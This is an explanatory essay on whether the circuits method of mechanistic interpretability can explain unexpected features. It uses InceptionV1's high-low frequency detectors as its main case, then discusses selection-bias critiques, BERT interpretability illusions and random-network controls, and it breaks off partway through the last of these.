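# Can the circuits method explain only intuitive features? The evidence from unexpected neurons

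## The circuits method and the worry about it

A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a person wrote, and the people who train one usually cannot say how it reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the network's internal parts. In the circuits method, one of the field's founding approaches, researchers identify the properties of the input that a network represents internally, which they call features. They then use the network's numerical settings to work out how it builds and uses each feature. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI developed the method on image classifiers from about 2018, and other researchers later extended it to language models. From early on, one question about the method was whether it can explain only features that people would have guessed anyway.

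### Inside an image classifier

Most of the early work concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. It takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and puts out a probability for each of a thousand categories, many of them breeds of dog. Layers of neurons lie in between. A neuron here is only a small calculation. It takes the numbers that neurons in the layer before it have produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

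activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result is the neuron's activation, and researchers say that the neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. An automatic procedure sets the weights during training. It repeatedly runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts every weight a little in whichever direction reduces the errors.

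InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, and a neuron that detects an edge in one corner detects the same edge everywhere. The network has around 10,000 neurons if each is counted once rather than once per position, according to Distill, the online journal that published the early circuits articles. That is few enough for a group of people to go through them one at a time.

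### Three claims, and the example of curves

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sets out the assumptions behind the circuits method as three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions (weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, the simplest being a single neuron), and that people can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small computations that people can also understand. For example, a neuron that detects cars draws on wheel detectors at the bottom of its patch of image and window detectors at the top. The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even ones that learn different tasks.

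Olah and colleagues called their three claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Their evidence for universality was anecdotal. It consisted of a couple of simple features that recurred in several well-known vision networks. They thought the method could still work without universality, but not without the other two claims.

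Curve detectors were their leading example. In a layer of InceptionV1 named mixed3b, a family of neurons responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves of one orientation, and together they span the full circle. Hardly anyone finds this surprising, since neuroscientists already knew of cells in the visual cortex of animals that respond to curves. The review *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* cites several reports of them in V4, a middle stage of visual processing in monkeys. Tang, Song and colleagues later mapped such cells in macaques (*Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, 2020) and found patches about half a millimetre across in which neurons responded more to curves than to straight-edged shapes. Some of these neurons responded mainly to curves of a particular orientation.

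It is also easy to imagine how a network might build a curve detector, since a curve is a chain of short edges, each turned slightly from the last. The network's weights fit this description. A curve detector in mixed3b draws mainly on line detectors and cruder curve detectors from earlier in the network. A 5-by-5 grid of weights links it to a cruder detector of the same orientation, and the strong positive weights lie in the shape of the curve. Cruder detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it all along the curve. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial version of the circuit from scratch on these principles, and its neurons responded to test curves in roughly the same way as the natural ones.

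### Finding out what a neuron detects

To understand a circuit, researchers first need to know what its neurons respond to. They can find out with feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel would have to change for the neuron to fire more strongly, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. Patterns appear in the final image because they raised the neuron's activation, so the image is evidence of what makes the neuron fire, such as curves for a curve detector.

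Without constraints, the procedure produces noisy patterns that excite the neuron but do not occur in real photographs. It also tends to show only one of the things a neuron responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, dealt with this second problem by making several images at once and rewarding differences between them. One neuron's single image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Some images in the varied set had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur.

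As a check, the researcher runs real photographs through the network and collects those that make the neuron fire, called dataset examples. For the fur neuron, they included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of fur. Dataset examples show how a neuron behaves in ordinary use, but they make it hard to separate things that tend to occur together. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the curve detectors are of clocks, and someone who saw only those might well call it a clock detector.

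Tuning curves, a standard tool of neuroscience, help with that sort of confusion. The researcher draws artificial images, varies one property step by step, and plots the neuron's activation. When the property is the orientation of a curve, each detector's activation peaks at its own orientation and falls on either side, where neighboring detectors in the family respond instead. None of them responds strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. Olah and colleagues also examined the weights to see how the network builds a neuron and which later neurons use it. They conceded that all this evidence does not fully rule out the possibility that a neuron also responds to some rare second stimulus.

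### From neurons to directions

Many neurons respond to more than one feature in these tests. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so the neuron is not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are a serious obstacle to the circuits method because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for twenty-five possible connections, too many to consider one by one.

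The usual explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these overlapping directions for extra features with little interference, as long as the features that share neurons seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues found what looks like a case of this in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron devoted to cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Superposition is still a hypothesis, at least for large language models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

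If features lie along overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find the directions, and the standard tool is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and each f gives the strength of that feature in the present input. Training penalizes both the error of the reconstruction and the total size of the f's. The second penalty pushes most of them to zero, so that only a few features are active at a time.

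Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this tool to the network where the circuits method began. The network had no curve neurons for some orientations. The autoencoder found curve features, each spread over several neurons, that filled some of these gaps. It also split a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves of two very different orientations, into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. The leftover feature shrank as Gorton raised the penalty on active features, which suggests that it was an artefact of the tool. These are selected examples from what Gorton calls a very early report, and they do not show how often the tool succeeds.

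Because of results like these, researchers have moved from studying neurons to studying directions. A neuron is an identifiable part of the network, but a direction has to be found, and the result depends on the method used to find it. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders with the same design and training data, but different random starting values, often share fewer than half their features. They advise treating an autoencoder's dictionary of features as one valid approximate description of the activations, with no guarantee that its entries are the features the network uses.

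### The worry, and three meanings of "unintuitive"

Curve detectors demonstrate the circuits method well but are a rather weak test of it. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that it is no surprise people can understand features they might have guessed a network would contain. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) raised the worry that with the circuits approach "we might only be able to understand a limited set of highly-intuitive features". If so, the growing list of explained neurons would include only the easy ones, and much of the network's computation might depend on features that the method can't explain.

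Their answer was a family of neurons they had not expected, which fire where fine detail on one side of an image patch meets smooth content on the other. From these they concluded that it is possible to understand "at least somewhat unintuitive features". This claim is modest because one good case is enough to support it. It leaves open how common such cases are and how unintuitive a feature the method can explain.

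The field's own definitions lend the worry some support. *Zoom In* calls a feature meaningful if it responds to a property of the input that someone could articulate. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret, and they add that most research has focused on concepts people readily understand, while the rest remain underexplored. Definitions like these exclude from the start whatever people can't describe. Stating the worry requires a wider definition, in which a feature is any property of the input that a network represents, whether or not people can understand it.

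"Unintuitive" is also ambiguous. It can mean *unexpected*, so that a feature counts as unintuitive if nobody predicted it before looking, even if it proves simple. For example, Wenger, Maimon and colleagues (2024), in *Hearing temperatures*, asked 84 people whether they could tell by ear if water being poured was hot or cold, and 80% said they could not. A separate group of 41 then listened to recordings and judged the water hot 71% of the time when it was at 85°C and 26% of the time when it was at 5°C. So the sound does carry information about temperature, which most people would have denied, but this fact is easy to state and understand. Olah and colleagues had this meaning of "unintuitive" in mind, since they described an intuitive feature as one that people might guess in advance and found their own unexpected detectors quite simple once understood. Under this meaning, the worry is that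 the method finds only what researchers already had in mind, and a single unexpected feature, properly explained, is enough to refute a strict version of it.

A feature can also be *hard to describe*, meaning that no short description in existing words fits it, though people might learn it with effort. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the Dutch word "gezelligheid" as a human example. It means something like warmth and cosiness in company, sometimes with friendship mixed in, and English has no single word for it. They suspect that machines have such concepts too. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players found very surprising, and according to the paper the general idea behind the move is still not understood. Such features are a worry for the circuits method because it usually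 ends in a short label, such as "curve detector", and a hard-to-describe feature would have either no short label or a misleading one. Explaining the feature might then take a new word and a lot of teaching. An unexpected feature that can be described in one plain sentence is little evidence that the method can explain features that are hard to describe.

A feature may instead be *alien*. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the term for concepts that matter to a network's computation but that no explanation could make understandable to people. It distinguishes these from concepts that people do not have yet but could acquire. Similarly, no amount of training could teach a dog the concept of a mortgage. In this sense the worry is about a limit in principle, and it is much harder to test. Explaining individual features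 cannot refute it, because a feature that somebody has come to understand was never alien. The method would fail on this ground only if networks contained such concepts and depended on them heavily, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it as an open conjecture that networks do not.

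## High-low frequency detectors as a counterexample

Schubert and colleagues offered high-low frequency detectors in answer to the worry that the circuits method explains only intuitive features. The OpenAI group found these neurons while surveying the early layers of InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. There are fifteen of them in mixed3a, the layer just before the main curve detectors, and they all fire where fine detail meets smoother content. Nobody had predicted them, and Olah and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that the neurons confused them at first.

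Only the researchers can confirm that the neurons surprised them, but their explanation of the neurons rests on experiments and on the weights of a public network, which anyone can examine. The explanation has to cover both what the neurons detect and how the network computes it.

### Fine detail and coarse detail

The "frequency" in the neurons' name is spatial frequency, which measures how rapidly brightness alternates across an image. In a striped pattern, it is the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance, so a fence with fifty narrow slats has a higher spatial frequency than a fence of the same length with five wide boards. Ordinary photographs contain many frequencies. High frequencies carry edges and fine texture such as fur, gravel or print, while low frequencies carry gradual changes of light and shade. Blurring a photograph removes the high frequencies and leaves the low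 ones.

Suppose a brown bird sits in front of an out-of-focus brown hedge of the same colour and average brightness. A neuron that compares brightness across the bird's outline would hardly respond, but one that compares spatial frequency would respond strongly, because the feathers contain high frequencies and the hedge contains only low ones. High-low frequency detectors compare spatial frequency in this way, each in a particular direction. One fires for fine detail on the left and coarse content on the right, another for fine detail above and coarse content below, and others cover the remaining orientations.

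### What makes the neurons fire

The first evidence for this description came from feature visualization, which produced images for these neurons with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. The direction of the change differed from neuron to neuron. This is evidence that the contrast between the patterns itself helps make the neuron fire.

Schubert and colleagues also generated a deliberately varied set of images to look for a second preference, and they show the results for one detector, number 136. Every image contains the contrast between fine and coarse. Other patterns appear along the boundary, but probably too far from the centre of the patch to affect the neuron much. The researchers were "reasonably confident" that any other preference would have left some trace in these images. That seems fair for a strong preference, but less so for a stimulus that excites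 the neuron only a little, because the procedure is designed to find images that excite it a lot.

Next they collected the photographs that activate the neuron most. Many show a sharply focused, textured object against a blurred background, such as the metal lattice of a microphone, the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird, or the rubber dots on the pointing stick of a laptop keyboard. But the neuron also fires where the brushed metal case of a music player meets its shiny screen, and for the lettering of a watermark. In these cases the texture changes although no object ends, which is evidence against the most obvious alternative description, that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects.

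To measure the tuning curves, the researchers drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and rotated them in steps. They also varied the ratio between the two frequencies, because they did not know how large the difference had to be and wanted to check whether the orientation result would hold at different ratios. Each detector fired over a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors covered all 360 degrees. Line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees, since a line looks the same after half a turn. Half a turn of a high-low pattern swaps the fine and coarse sides, and the network has separate neurons for the two arrangements.

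The artificial images contain no objects, animals or camera blur, so a neuron that responded to feathers or microphones, and to frequency only by coincidence, would probably not have fired for them.

### How the network builds a detector

Besides describing what the neurons respond to, the circuits method must explain how the weights produce that response. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* sets out two ways the neurons might get their orientation. In one, the previous layer already contains cruder neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse texture in a particular direction, and the detectors refine them, much as later curve detectors refine earlier ones. In the other, the previous layer has no neurons that detect this change. Some of its neurons respond to fine texture and others to coarse texture, whatever the direction, and the orientation comes entirely from where each detector takes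 input from each kind.

To find out which was right, the researchers looked at the weights from the previous layer, conv2d2. For detector 110, most of the strongly connected neurons fell into two groups. Neurons in one group excite the detector when they fire on the left of its patch and inhibit it when they fire on the right, while those in the other group do the reverse. The other detectors showed the same division with the positions rotated, and the researchers were surprised to find that the two groups consisted of the same neurons each time. One group appeared to respond to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones.

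Sorting neurons into groups by eye is open to wishful thinking, so they repeated the exercise with an automatic procedure called non-negative matrix factorization. It takes a large table of numbers and approximates it with a few simpler components. Here the table holds the weight from every neuron in conv2d2, at every position in the patch, to every detector. With two components, the approximation is

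weight(detector, position, neuron) ≈ A(detector, position) × F(neuron) + B(detector, position) × G(neuron)

F and G list each earlier neuron's share in each component, and all the detectors in the family use the same two lists. A and B map where each component excites or inhibits a detector, and these maps differ between detectors. The shares in F and G cannot be negative, which gives the method its name, but the numbers in the maps can have either sign. The layer conv2d2 has 192 neurons and the patch is a three-by-three grid, so each detector has 1,728 weights from that layer. The factorization replaces them with eighteen numbers, nine in each map, and the two shared lists.

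An algorithm told to find two components will always return two, so the result means something only if the components make sense. Schubert and colleagues checked this by applying feature visualization to each component. One produced a generic fine texture and the other a generic coarse one, so they named the components the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency. Neither depends on a single neuron. The five largest neuron weights range from 0.93 to 0.55 in the HF-factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the LF-factor.

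The factors might still have been responding to certain fine and coarse patterns rather than to frequency in general. To test this, the researchers made artificial images that each contained a single frequency, varied the frequency and rotation, and measured each factor's response. Rotation made little difference. Averaged over all rotations, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. The HF-factor also responded slightly to bright greens and magentas, which may be why the generated images for the detectors have only those colours on their fine side.

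In maps A and B, the HF-factor excites a detector wherever the LF-factor inhibits it, and vice versa, so the signs in one map are nearly the reverse of those in the other. A detector for fine detail on the left has positive HF weights on the left and negative ones on the right, with the LF weights reversed. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also notes a 1-2-1 pattern in each column of weights, in which the middle position counts about twice as much as the positions above and below it. The Sobel filter, a standard formula for finding edges in image processing, has the same pattern. The detector finds changes in texture in roughly the way the Sobel filter finds changes in brightness.

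These results favour the view that orientation comes from the arrangement of unoriented parts. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses the circuit as its simplest example of how a network makes rotated copies of a feature. Each detector has the same pattern of weights, rotated to a different angle. The paper also reports the pattern elsewhere in InceptionV1 with other components. For example, the network combines components for colour and for black and white to make neurons that fire where a coloured area meets a colourless one.

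### One detector in numbers

The arithmetic of a detector is simple enough to do by hand. In the following example the numbers are invented, but the signs follow those in the network. It divides the patch into a left half and a right half and writes H and L for the output of the HF-factor and the LF-factor in each. A detector for fine detail on the left then computes

activation = max(0, H(left) − H(right) − L(left) + L(right) − 0.3)

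where 0.3 is a threshold that the evidence has to exceed. Suppose that sharp texture gives H = 0.9 and L = 0.2, and that blurred content gives H = 0.1 and L = 0.8.

| Patch | H left | H right | L left | L right | Sum after threshold | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp left, blurred right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Blurred left, sharp right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.7 | 0 |
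| Sharp throughout | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Blurred throughout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |

For the sharp-left patch, the difference in H contributes 0.8 and the difference in L contributes 0.6, for a total of 1.4 before the threshold and 1.1 after it. The reversed patch gives −1.4 before the threshold, and the cut-off at zero makes the output 0. In a uniform patch, the left and right halves cancel exactly, however sharp or blurred the patch is. The detector therefore doesn't respond to a patch full of fur, so it is not a simple texture detector.

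The same formula accounts for orientation. If the patch is sharp at the top and blurred at the bottom, its left and right sides both have H = 0.5 and L = 0.5, so they cancel again and the detector does not activate. A weaker contrast in the preferred direction gives a weaker response. If the texture on the left is slightly blurred, with H = 0.6 and L = 0.4, and the right is blurred as before, the activation falls from 1.1 to 0.6.

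### What the next layer does with the detectors

If the detectors had no sensible use later in the network, we would have a reason to doubt the explanation. Schubert and colleagues looked for their use in the next layer, mixed3b. They ranked its neurons by the combined strength of their weights from all the high-low detectors and examined the top twenty. Eight help detect boundaries, mainly between objects or between an object and its background. The others include neurons for bumps, notches, and shapes resembling lines or curves, and at least one texture neuron.

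Boundary detectors in mixed3b combine several kinds of evidence. Neuron 345, which responds to vertical boundaries, receives excitation from detectors for edges, colour contrast and line endings, and from high-low detectors. High-low detectors for changes across a vertical line excite it strongly, whether the fine side is on the left or the right. This makes sense because an object can lie on either side of its outline.

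We can extend the worked example to show how this happens by adding a second detector with all four signs reversed, which fires for fine detail on the right, and a boundary neuron that adds the two detectors' activations. The boundary neuron receives 1.1 when the sharp side is on the left, 1.1 when it is on the right, and 0 when the patch is uniform. Without the cut-off at zero, the two detectors' totals would add up to −0.6 for every patch in the table, so the boundary neuron could not distinguish a boundary from a uniform surface.

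Negative weights from the detectors are also useful. High-low frequency detectors excite neuron 314, a double boundary detector, where a boundary should appear and inhibit it where the object should continue unbroken. A sudden change of texture in the middle of what should be one surface therefore reduces the neuron's activation.

Neuron 376, another of these later neurons that the article calls an object boundary detector, prefers boundaries with fur on one side. When Gorton applied a sparse autoencoder to the layer, it appeared to split this neuron into two features with the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries of fur. This complicates the description of neuron 376, but it fits the idea that high-low detectors supply evidence of boundaries, since both features detect boundaries.

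### The same detectors in other networks

High-low frequency detectors also appear in networks other than InceptionV1, which makes it less likely that they are an accident of one network's training. Schubert and colleagues found similar families in AlexNet, which dates from 2012, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, the detectors were individual neurons rather than directions combining several neurons, and the family covered the full circle of orientations. The neurons also sat at similar depths. Counted in layers, they were about 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and about 33% of the way through InceptionV4 and InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues show further examples in VGG19.

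The mechanism also recurred. The researchers factorized the weights in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50, and each time found one factor for high frequencies and one for low frequencies, with nearly opposite spatial maps. This is better evidence than a resemblance between neurons, because two neurons can respond to the same images for different reasons.

Most of these networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the detectors might reflect something about that dataset. In a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, the researchers found only three candidate detectors, for changes from left to right, from top to bottom and from bottom to top. They expected networks trained on most practical image datasets to develop the detectors, though they could imagine an artificial dataset that would not produce them.

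In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used another method to look for the feature. They collected the photographs that most strongly activate InceptionV1's high-low neurons and mixed them with an equal number of random ones. They trained copies of a different network, ResNet-18, on a tenth of ImageNet and tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, could tell the two sets apart. The probes did best in the middle layers and worse in the earliest and latest.

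A probe might succeed at this task by detecting boundaries of any kind. To rule that out, Konz and colleagues trained further probes to separate the high-low photographs from photographs that strongly activate InceptionV1's boundary and curve neurons. These probes were right about 75 to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test set contained only 20 photographs, so this is limited evidence that high-low detectors are distinct from boundary detectors. A probe also shows only that a layer contains the information, not that the network uses it. The paper notes in passing that neuroscientists have arguably found an analogous feature in the visual cortex of mice.

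DINO, a vision model trained without explicit supervision about depth, offers a looser parallel. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) identifies the features that matter most when DINO's activations are used to estimate depth. One group responds to abrupt changes in fine detail or texture, while others respond to converging lines or shadows. The first group resembles high-low frequency detectors in what it responds to, but this does not show that DINO computes these features the way InceptionV1 does.

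### Where the explanation is incomplete

The account of the mechanism relies on a simplification. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, the network has a small set of intermediate neurons with their own cut-off at zero. Schubert and colleagues ignored this cut-off when they multiplied the weights to get a single weight from each conv2d2 neuron to each detector, and again when they traced the circuit back another layer. They concede that this is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior" but defend it as a guide to influence, because it shows how a detector would respond if the neurons in between did fire.

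The boundary neuron in the worked example shows that leaving out a cut-off can cause serious errors. The danger is smaller here because the tuning curves come from the real network, with every cut-off in place, and match what the simplified weights predict. A serious error in the simplification would probably have produced a mismatch. Small errors could have gone unnoticed, though, and the article gives no figure for how closely the two factors reproduce the original weights.

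The intermediate step may also have made the factorization look cleaner, because it forces the activations of conv2d2 through a small number of neurons, which is itself a kind of factorization. The researchers raised this point and gave a good answer, which is that similar factors appear in other networks without such a bottleneck.

One neuron does not fit the two-factor picture well. Neuron 181 in conv2d2 responds to a contrast between textures, so it already has some spatial structure, like the cruder oriented neurons of the rejected hypothesis. If the detectors used that structure, detector 70 should have a solid stripe of positive weights from neuron 181 down the middle of its patch, where the two textures meet. Instead, the weights look like those from an ordinary high-frequency neuron, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The researchers suggest that neuron 181 may simply respond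 more strongly to fine patterns. That would reconcile it with the two-factor picture, but they report no test of it.

A larger gap concerns weak activations. The photographs in the article are those that activate the detector most, so they reveal little about what activates it weakly. When Konz and colleagues assembled their set of photographs, they had to use only the top 0.001% of ImageNet to get images that clearly contained the contrast. Images that activate the neurons less may contain faint or messy versions of the same contrast, or something else that excites them slightly.

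For curves, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) did examine the weaker activations. In *Curve Detectors*, they sampled photographs from across the whole range of one neuron's activations. Cammarata then sorted over 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The labels matched the strong activations well. Cammarata saw no curve in many of the weakly activating images, although closer analysis revealed subtle curves in many of these. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The high-low detectors might do as well on such a test, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does not report one.

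The paper also does not report what happens if someone removes the detectors. Their strong weights to boundary neurons suggest that they matter for finding boundaries, but the network might still find boundaries from other cues, such as edges and colour contrast. For another circuit, Olah reported in the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that InceptionV1 misclassified right-facing animals after the group removed a neuron for right-facing heads and necks.

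### The test that curve detectors passed

The strictest test of the curve explanation was the artificial circuit in *Curve Circuits*, which the researchers built without any training. They turned their account of how curve detectors work into a small computer program that set the weights of an empty network. According to Olah, the circuit covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, from the first simple filters to the curve detectors. The artificial neurons resembled the natural ones for drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

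This test is harder to pass than the earlier ones. Someone can predict a tuning curve with only a vague idea of the mechanism, but to write the program they have to choose a value for every weight. Whatever the explanation omits will be missing from the copy's behaviour, because the trained network's remaining weights aren't there to supply it.

The copy reproduced the response to drawn curves but lacked the natural neurons' tolerance of different colours and textures. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the copy's weights as "hand-tuned", and tuning can help a copy match even if the principles behind it are not quite right. Still, the copy shows that the principles are sufficient to produce curve detectors, and it shows this more directly than inspecting the trained weights could.

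The published work contains no such copy of the high-low detectors. Olah and colleagues wrote that all seven techniques they had used on curve detectors, including the rebuilding, could be applied to high-low detectors "with some tweaking". *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, which came out ten months later, contains generated images, photographs, artificial patterns and an analysis of the weights into and out of the detectors, but no rebuilt circuit. The worked example above is no substitute, because it takes the outputs of the HF-factor and the LF-factor as given. A copy would have to start from pixels and construct the neurons that respond to fine and coarse texture, which the article explains in much less detail than the detectors.

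Because some tests are missing, the account may be wrong in its details. For example, the detectors may also respond to some other stimulus, or they may matter less to the network than estimated. The central claim that they detect a contrast in spatial frequency seems much less likely to be wrong, because they fire for artificial patterns that contain little else, and in the directions predicted from their weights. If the researchers were as surprised as they report, the high-low frequency detectors refute the claim that the circuits method cannot explain any unexpected feature.

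## The objection that researchers find what they expect

Critics can accept the account of high-low frequency detectors and still doubt that it shows much about the circuits method. Researchers choose what to study, how to describe it and what to publish, and each choice favours features that people can understand. They could therefore publish explanations of many neurons even if the method could not explain most of the network, and some of those explanations could be wrong.

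### Where selection can enter

Selection can begin when researchers choose which neurons to study. A layer of InceptionV1 may have hundreds, and a researcher with only a few weeks will naturally pick one whose generated images already look recognizable. If so, the published cases should come mostly from neurons with clear visualizations and from layers near the input, where features are simplest. Randomly chosen neurons should also be much harder to explain.

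Researchers also choose which explanations to try. People tend to start with concepts they already have and stop at the first one that fits the examples in front of them. If researchers do this, some published labels would fit the data they were based on but fail on other data. Researchers would also find plausible labels where there is nothing to explain, such as in a network with random weights.

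Selective publication would add to the problem, because researchers seldom publish attempts that end in confusion. If so, the literature should contain many reports of success and few of neurons that someone studied at length and gave up on. Success rates should also be lower when researchers commit in advance to reporting every case.

These kinds of selection cause different problems. If researchers choose easy neurons or publish only successes, the explained neurons are unrepresentative, but each explanation may still be right. If they settle too quickly on a familiar explanation, the explanation itself may be wrong. Schubert and colleagues' modest claim requires only one correct explanation, so settling too quickly on familiar explanations threatens it most directly.

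### The demand for hypotheses that could fail

Three months before *High-Low Frequency Detectors* came out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Inspecting visualizations by eye invites cherry-picking, intentional or not. People can also see their own expectations in an ambiguous picture, as in a Rorschach test. Leavitt and Morcos listed several of Olah's articles among the work that based its claims only on visualization or other qualitative evidence.

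One case study concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that many methods for making these maps produced nearly the same results as before. The maps often resembled the output of an ordinary edge detector. People find edges meaningful, so the maps had looked right even though they revealed little about what the network had learned.

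The other case study concerns single neurons, which can be easy to describe and still matter little to the network. One network seemed to have a neuron for the sentiment of a text, but removing that neuron hardly affected the network's ability to judge sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to particular categories, and found that the networks largely did without such neurons. This result shows why a clear label is poor evidence of a neuron's role, but it does not show that early visual features are unimportant, because selectivity for a category such as "cat" is different from selectivity for curves or spatial frequency.

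They wanted predictions about function instead. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is a weak hypothesis, because finding selective neurons reveals little about what they do. A strong one would predict that removing curve neurons lowers the network's accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It would also predict how that drop compares with the drop from removing curve directions spread over many neurons.

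The evidence on high-low frequency detectors meets part of this standard. Schubert and colleagues described two possible circuits that implied different weights, and the network's weights supported one of them. The prediction that artificial patterns would activate the neurons could also have failed. But the researchers did not report removing the detectors, so they left the strong kind of hypothesis untested.

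Leavitt and Morcos also considered existence proofs generally weak, except when there is strong prior evidence that the thing does not exist. The worry about the circuits method comes close to that exception, because it amounts to a prediction that no one will find an unintuitive feature the method can explain.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that later causal and mechanistic studies state falsifiable hypotheses more often than the research Leavitt and Morcos criticized, though the hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. According to the paper, a properly falsifiable claim needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure. Features from sparse autoencoders are not very stable, because the dictionary can change a lot from one training run to the next.

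### One neuron with several apparent meanings

A neuron's label can fit one set of examples perfectly and fail on the next. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for BERT, a language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used the model to turn each sentence into 768 numbers, treated each number as the activation of a final-layer neuron, and collected the sentences that activated each neuron most.

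Neuron 221 seemed to have an obvious meaning on questions from Quora, where the sentences that activated it most asked what various songs were about. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a simple explanation and no reason to doubt it.

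To find out how common this was, the researchers examined 25 randomly chosen neurons using four collections with about 625,000 sentences in total. For comparison, they also examined 33 random directions, each a random mixture of all 768 numbers. Two people read the ten sentences that most activated each neuron or direction, along with 29 sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which sets were drawn at random. The table gives the share of sets in which both readers found a pattern.

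| Source of the ten sentences | Both readers found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% |
| Random directions | 82% |
| Random draws | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

The result for random directions is more troubling for the circuits method. A random direction has no special role in the network, yet its top sentences looked just as meaningful as a neuron's. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT represents sentences as points in a space. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often alike. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to another.

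Some of the patterns may still reflect something general. The researchers checked whether words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Between 23 and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend within a single collection, but only 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. A few labels would therefore have held on different data, but a researcher with only one collection could not have known which.

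ImageNet is also a single collection, so the photographs of microphones and hummingbirds that activate the high-low frequency detectors would be weak evidence on their own. But the detectors responded to the same contrast in a second collection, made up of artificial patterns that look very little like photographs. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not trace how BERT's weights build a neuron. Their result is a strong reason not to infer a neuron's meaning from its top examples, but it gives much less reason to doubt an explanation that the weights also support.

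### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

If a procedure detects what a network has learned, it should give very different results on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used transformer language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

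For each model size, they trained autoencoders on the finished model and on three randomized versions. The first was the model before any training. In the second, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. In the third, they did the same but kept the trained tables that convert words to numbers and back. They also included a control, which kept the trained weights but received new random numbers each time a word occurred, so that a feature had nothing consistent to respond to.

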